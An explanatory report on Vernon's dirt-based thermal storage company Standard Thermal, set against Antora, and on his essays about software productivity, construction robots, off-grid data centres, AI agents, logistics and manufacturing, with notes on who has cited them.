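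The electrical code was unexpectedly difficult to meet because American solar equipment is designed for arrays with an inverter and an alternating-current connection. Almost no safety gear exists for an off-grid direct-current array of this size. The company bought discontinued parts on eBay to finish the test site and began designing its own controllers. Vernon called the project the most extreme "global optimization problem" he had worked on, because a saving in one part kept causing a cost crisis in another.

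Vernon expected to build and test a modular commercial version within several months and to install the first customer systems in 2026. The most likely buyers were sites that burn more than about 50,000 gallons of propane a year and owners of oversized solar arrays who also need heat in winter.

### Objections

pfdietz shared the post on Hacker News in *Standard Thermal*, under a headline that called the storage 500 times cheaper than batteries, and the thread had 195 comments within seven hours. Many readers raised the conversion losses and the price of a turbine. Vernon had addressed both in the post by starting with customers who want heat and leaving electricity to old coal plants.

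Others wondered why anyone would turn sunlight into electricity and then into heat, when mirrors or black pipes could collect the heat directly with less waste. The post deals with this only indirectly. Electric heaters easily reach high temperatures, and panels have become so cheap that wasting sunlight matters less than avoiding complicated machinery.

The post does not address how to repair the pipes. A leaking pipe in the middle of a 600 °C mound is very hard to reach, and the operator cannot switch the heat off. Letting the mound cool could take years and would waste the stored energy. A few pipes might fail without much harm if the mound had spares, but a test site less than a year old could not show how often pipes would fail over thirty years.

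Investors and others often ask Vernon what would protect a dirt-pile business from competitors. He answers that permits, certifications and a record that lenders trust take years to acquire, and he also expects some protection from patents. The slow process helps whichever company gets established first, but Standard Thermal has to go through it too.

### Money and customers since then

In August 2025 Vernon said that Standard Thermal planned to spin out of Orca Sciences and close a funding round early in 2026. It seems to have kept to that schedule. *Standard Thermal Corp*, a page on the company-filings site Innolope, shows that on 8 April 2026 the company reported raising $10,808,173 in a Form D, the notice American companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling shares privately. The page lists Edmond, Oklahoma, as the company's base and Vernon, Dourado and Fridrik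 Larusson as directors.

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a customer system, so it was unconfirmed whether the company had met its target of a first installation in 2026. It may have one under construction that it hasn't announced, since a small firm heating a farm or a mine has little reason to do so.

### Antora's shorter storage

Other companies are further ahead with heat storage, but their systems store heat for days instead of months. Antora (2026) announced on 19 May that it was commissioning a 5-gigawatt-hour system beside an ethanol plant in Big Stone City, South Dakota, less than a year after construction began. More than 200 units hold heat in blocks of solid carbon. Antora's *Powering South Dakota Industry with Affordable Energy* gives the output as 50 megawatts, so a full charge would last about 100 hours. For the same output, a dirt system built to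 Vernon's ratio would need 75 gigawatt-hours of storage and more than 900,000 tons of dirt.

Antora also avoids expensive electricity in a different way, by charging from the grid at a special rate. Gallucci reported in *The hidden innovation behind Antora's massive new heat battery* that the company worked with the local utility on the rate, which makes charging cheap when nearby wind and solar farms produce a surplus. Regulators in three states approved it. Standard Thermal doesn't need such an agreement because its panels are off-grid, but it has to put them on land next to the customer.

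| | Standard Thermal | Antora |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Dirt from the site | Solid carbon blocks |
| Temperature | 600 °C or more | Up to about 2,400 °C |
| Storage per megawatt of output | 1,500 megawatt-hours (planned) | 100 megawatt-hours (Big Stone) |
| Electricity | Off-grid solar panels | Grid, mostly during surpluses |
| Largest system reported | 100-kilowatt test site | 5 gigawatt-hours, in commissioning in May 2026 |
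| Money raised in 2026 | $10.8 million | $550 million |

Vernon argued in 2025 that every other serious company in the field was making a mistake by building elaborate systems that hold a few days of heat at most. Such systems compete directly with batteries, which he thought were already cheaper than many of them. He had been more favorable to the idea in 2023, when he suggested that a 100-hour store of heat in bricks could run an old coal plant at a price close to that of gas.

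Antora's customers evidently disagree with the later view. The ethanol plant signed a long-term contract for heat, and Bonner (2026), in *Antora Energy announces 5.8GWh 'multi-day' thermal energy storage project in Kansas, US*, reported a second large project in October, at another biorefinery. Vernon's claim about the cost is harder to judge, because Antora would not tell Gallucci what the South Dakota system cost.

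## Vernon's writing on software, robots and AI, and who has taken it up

Vernon is enthusiastic about cheap energy but doubtful about software. In *Software's Impact on Productivity* (August 2021), he asked why computers had done so little for American productivity growth, which fell after 1970 and recovered only briefly around the turn of the century. He meant total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more workers and equipment cannot explain. He answered that most software is a management technology.

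Vernon thought software spread slowly, as management techniques do, because a company has to define its own processes, and often rethink them, before anyone can turn them into code. Technologies such as electricity, steel and railways, which economists call general-purpose technologies, spread fast because a few talented people do the hard work and sell the result in a form that other businesses can easily use. Management techniques are much harder to copy. Thousands of carmakers have existed in the United States, but only a few managed to adopt the assembly line, and the public saw little benefit until those few had taken a large share of the market.

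He illustrated the difficulty with a classroom game in which students tell a teacher how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they say to put peanut butter on the bread, the teacher puts the whole jar on it. People fill such gaps with tacit knowledge, which they pick up by watching and practising. The kind of computer Vernon was describing has none, so a programmer has to spell out every case. He told Patel a year later that the easy cases are automated first, and each further step needs more code to handle rarer exceptions.

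The gains from automation also depend on which process a company automates. In 1916 the Pullman Company's rail-car factory depended on a brass works where seven managers could not keep up with orders from other departments. Pullman made those departments fill in detailed forms and employed 47 clerks to process them. The savings on each car paid for the clerks many times over, because the brass works had been delaying the whole factory. Software companies usually sell tools for accounting or human resources, which rarely delay the rest of a business. Vernon expected larger gains from companies like Amazon that rebuild an industry's central process in code, but rebuilding it takes decades. Amazon was founded in 1994 and still had less than 10% of American retail sales in 2020.

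He had little faith in AI at the time. He wrote that neural networks were "stupid, literally", because they failed on anything missing from their training data. But he conceded that software might do more for productivity if programmers' productivity grew faster than the complexity of the remaining problems.

AI coding tools, which have spread quickly since 2025, now test that condition. Even if they make programmers much faster, Vernon's argument implies that national productivity will respond slowly, because writing code was never the only slow part. The argument allows for a long delay before the gains appear, so it is hard to refute with a few years of data.

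### A house in a day

Vernon was more hopeful about robots. In *Rapid Construction Techniques*, published in April 2023, he described a 1980s competition in which workers built an ordinary house in under three hours. The build took months of planning, and many of the workers stood around waiting for their few minutes of work. He wrote that humanoid robots could avoid this waiting because the same machine could run a carpenter program and then a plumber program, day and night.

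A house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour, and Vernon thought a hundred robots could build most houses in a day. That estimate is a little generous, because a hundred robots supply 2,400 hours a day, so at human speed the largest houses would take just over two days. Later in the post he supposes a robot is half as capable as a person, which would double the time.

Cutting wages by 80% would lower the price of a new home by only about a quarter, because construction accounts for about 60% of the price and labour for half of that. Vernon hoped the speed would bring other benefits, such as ending the need for construction loans. He also expected builders with idle robots to push cities to issue permits faster, since a wait of several weeks is hard to justify for a house that takes a day to build.

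Vernon's biggest claim was that the United States would need about 11 million new robots a year for its labour force to grow at double-digit rates. A robot half as capable as a person, working 16 hours every day, does the work of about 1.4 full-time employees. At that rate, 11 million robots would add the equivalent of some 15 million workers, or a little over 9% of the labour force at the time, which is close to his figure. At Tesla's target price of $20,000 each, they would cost $220 billion a year, which he put at half the car industry's revenue.

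This is compatible with his doubts about software, because robots would add workers rather than rearrange the existing ones. He still thought AI software alone might not raise productivity quickly, since only so many jobs can be done entirely from a computer. He also admitted that robots might turn out like self-driving cars, impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in everyday use, though a robot that cuts a board in the wrong place does less harm than a car that hits a pedestrian.

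### Chips and power

In 2022 Vernon predicted to Patel that chips would run short before energy, but by April 2024 he was writing about how to power computing. In "How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable", he argued that solar panels and batteries could be a compelling way to run data centres if engineers optimised the design.

Going off-grid is appealing because it is faster. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that companies have asked American utilities and grid operators to connect roughly a terawatt of new load, more than the country's peak demand. Many of those requests are probably duplicates or speculation, but the grid operators still have to study them. An off-grid site avoids this queue, but it needs enough solar panels to run the computers and charge the batteries during the day, and some way to keep running through several cloudy days.

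Backup gas generators are the usual solution. An analysis described in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* found that a system getting 90% of its energy from solar would cost $23 more per megawatt-hour than one running on gas alone. That is about $200,000 a year for each megawatt of computing. The servers that use a megawatt cost more than $20 million, so a developer in a hurry could easily pay the difference. Even so, the first chapter of *Off-Grid Data Centers* (2026), a report for the industry by the law firm Troutman, is called "Developers Turn to Natural Gas".

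Vernon's 2022 forecast was about half right. Power has become a serious constraint, though largely because connections are slow. AI demand has also made memory chips scarce.

### Agents that can stop the line

By December 2024 Vernon had changed his mind about what AI could do. In *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* (2024), he wrote that models could finish in minutes a project that might take a competent person a day, if they had the context. They often lacked it, because much of what employees know about their company is not written down. This is the same difficulty as in the sandwich problem, except that the instructions can now be in English.

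He therefore advised companies to write down far more about how they work, and to let AI help maintain the documents. He also thought agents should spend less time waiting for people. A company could have agents draw up requirements and tests beforehand, instead of having several departments review finished work. It would then release work that passed gradually, while watching for errors.

Vernon borrowed the Toyota Production System's rule that any worker may stop the line. In his version, an AI agent would stop when its uncertainty crossed a threshold, and a person would respond within seconds or minutes. Waymo's driverless taxis already requested human help when uncertain. Vernon thought the best companies would minimize the time agents spend waiting, as Toyota minimizes inventory. He also wanted to abolish most low-level meetings.

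The weak point is that agents have to know when they are unsure. An agent that is confidently wrong will carry on, and an agent that wrote the tests may have made the same mistake. Gradual release helps with a website, where errors show up quickly, but much less with a building. Waymo was Vernon's only example of a company already doing any of this with AI.

### A phone case for 75 cents

Vernon also wrote about driverless transport, arguing in October 2024 that human drivers made transport ten times more expensive. He developed the idea in July 2025 in *AI's Impact on the Physical World*, where he claimed that logistics robots would matter much more than factory robots.

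A lorry driver costs about the same whether the vehicle carries 30 tons or a single parcel, so companies combine small loads into large ones. That requires distribution centres, where workers move each pallet several times at $3 to $5 a move. A small driverless electric vehicle could carry one pallet straight to the customer, which Vernon estimated would cost $0.10 to $0.15 a mile. He had recently paid $376 to have a pallet delivered from about 450 miles away, and at $0.10 a mile the journey would have cost $45.

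His most detailed estimate is for shipping a $9 phone case from a factory to a customer 500 miles away. He put today's logistics costs at around $6, including $2.59 for Amazon to stock the case. In the new system, the case travels in a small reusable container, on a pallet with 499 others, and passes through four hubs where drones move the containers between pallets. Another drone takes the case to the customer's house.

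| Step | Assumptions | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Handling at four hubs | One minute of drone time at each, at $2.50 an hour | $0.17 |
| 500 miles by road | $0.10 a mile, shared among 500 items | $0.10 |
| Final delivery by air | $0.03 a mile for 8 miles, and presumably 8 back | $0.48 |
| Total | | $0.75 |

Loading and unloading the pallet costs $0.25 each time, but shared among 500 items that is a twentieth of a cent.

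The last flight accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 75-cent total and is also the least certain part. Vernon named Manna as the cheapest drone-delivery company, at $4 a delivery with hopes of reaching $1. At $4, the total would be $4.27, a useful saving on $6 but not a revolutionary one. At $1, it would be $1.27. The road journey matters much less, since a half-empty pallet would add only 10 cents. The comparison also favors the new system because the $6 includes existing companies' overheads and profits, while the 75 cents includes almost none.

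The example does support his claim about factory robots. Making the case costs perhaps $0.50, so a robot arm might save a few cents, while better logistics might save several dollars. Vernon concluded that automated logistics would cut out middlemen in about 20% of the American economy and reorganise another 10% to 15%. Those figures measure the size of the industries affected, and he did not estimate how much the whole economy would grow.

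### Software before robot arms

In February 2026 Vernon applied the same reasoning to manufacturing. He argued in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that the United States is good at making things in large quantities but bad at making a few custom parts quickly. For a small order, the metal may be only a few percent of the cost. Most of the money goes on "soft costs", such as paying office workers to prepare a quote, program the machine and send the bill.

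Vernon's model company is SendCutSend, which began selling custom sheet-metal parts in 2018. A customer uploads a design and immediately learns whether the company can make it, what it will cost and when it will arrive. Software then programs the machines and schedules the job, so a part may need only a few minutes of human work. Vernon reports that the company has annual sales of more than $100 million and about 350 employees. He thinks companies like this could run their machines almost all the time, compared with 10% to 20% of the time in an ordinary small shop.

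SendCutSend fits his 2021 theory well. It rebuilt a fragmented industry's central process in software, and Vernon expects such companies to absorb much of the market. He describes AI as an accelerant for them. But flat sheet metal is an easy place to start, because a laser can cut a new shape without a new mould. Parts that need moulds or several suppliers will be harder to quote instantly.

Vernon puts robot arms last. An arm replaces hourly workers but needs programmers and technicians, who are scarce and expensive in America, and reprogramming it for every small order can cost more than it saves. China has plenty of underemployed engineers, which he thinks helps explain why it installs so many more robots. He accepts that software will make programming easier but still wants companies to automate their office work first. If AI makes the programming cheap enough, much of his case against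 the arms will no longer hold. He is equally cautious about humanoid robots in factories, though in 2023 he envisioned large numbers of them working on building sites.

### Dourado's essay and explosive growth

Dourado made a related argument in his January 2023 essay "Heretical Thoughts on AI". He thought AI would transform media but do little for economic growth, because media are only about 2% of the world economy. Housing, energy, transport and health care are much larger, and he believed regulation held them back more than a lack of technology did. He expected stagnation to continue unless politics changed, no matter how good the models became.

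In 2021 Vernon saw the obstacle as the complexity of the work itself, which better AI might reduce. His friend Dourado blamed rules that better AI would leave in place. Vernon's post on house building, published three months after Dourado's essay, suggests a possible answer, though he didn't present it as a reply. Very fast construction would give builders and customers a stronger reason to fight slow permits. The clearest recorded influence between the two is Dourado's on Vernon, whose 2021 post opens with Dourado's productivity chart.

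Readers of the essay objected online that software able to replace most workers would act like a growing population. This is the central idea in the debate over explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times faster than today's. If machines can do all the work, the limit on growth becomes how quickly factories and robots can produce more of themselves. In many models that assume full automation, the economy could double in a year or two.

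Vernon's 2023 assumptions give some support to that view. His $20,000 robot would do about 2,900 hours of human work a year. At $30 an hour, that would repay its price in about three months, before the cost of electricity, computing and repairs. His argument about software gives a reason to doubt the assumption of full automation. If the last tasks are the hardest to automate, people will still have to do them, and growth will depend on how quickly those people can work. AI that learns tacit knowledge from examples weakens this objection, but he has not said by how much.

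### Who cites Vernon

Most direct citations are of the 2021 software post, and several date from the month it appeared. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted it in *Why software hasn't done more to improve productivity* (2021) and called it "quite interesting". The New Zealand journalist Bill Bennett summarised it in *Business software has mysterious productivity gap*, a column that Scoop also carried. Patel called it "super fascinating" and spent about 20 minutes of the 2022 podcast on software productivity.

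Hacker News also discussed it, in *Why Doesn't Software Show Up in Productivity?* (2021). A reader called wantsanagent objected that steady growth might already include the benefits of software. In farming, computerised planning and planting had taken over as the gains from mechanisation ran out, so productivity kept rising at a similar rate. The objection is fair for agriculture. In the wider economy growth slowed, and software may have prevented a worse slowdown, but a productivity chart cannot show that.

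The later posts have had less visible influence. Climateer Investing's *AI's Impact on the Physical World* (2025) reposted the logistics article, and Famous quotes' *Speed can reindustrialize United States* (2026) summarised the one on manufacturing. Both appeared on personal blogs.

*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) credits Baranko and colleagues (2024), not Vernon, as the first to publicly set out and popularise the idea of the off-grid data centre. Vernon's post came out eight months before their December 2024 paper, but there is no evidence that they drew on his work, and several people could easily have had the idea when data centres were short of power and solar panels were cheap. No citation of Vernon has been found in the research on explosive growth either.

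The titles and summaries of Vernon's posts up to July 2026 include nothing on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), catastrophic risk or AI regulation. His writing on regulation is usually about reactors, power lines or building permits. He may have commented on AI safety elsewhere, but these posts are no basis for attributing a position to him.
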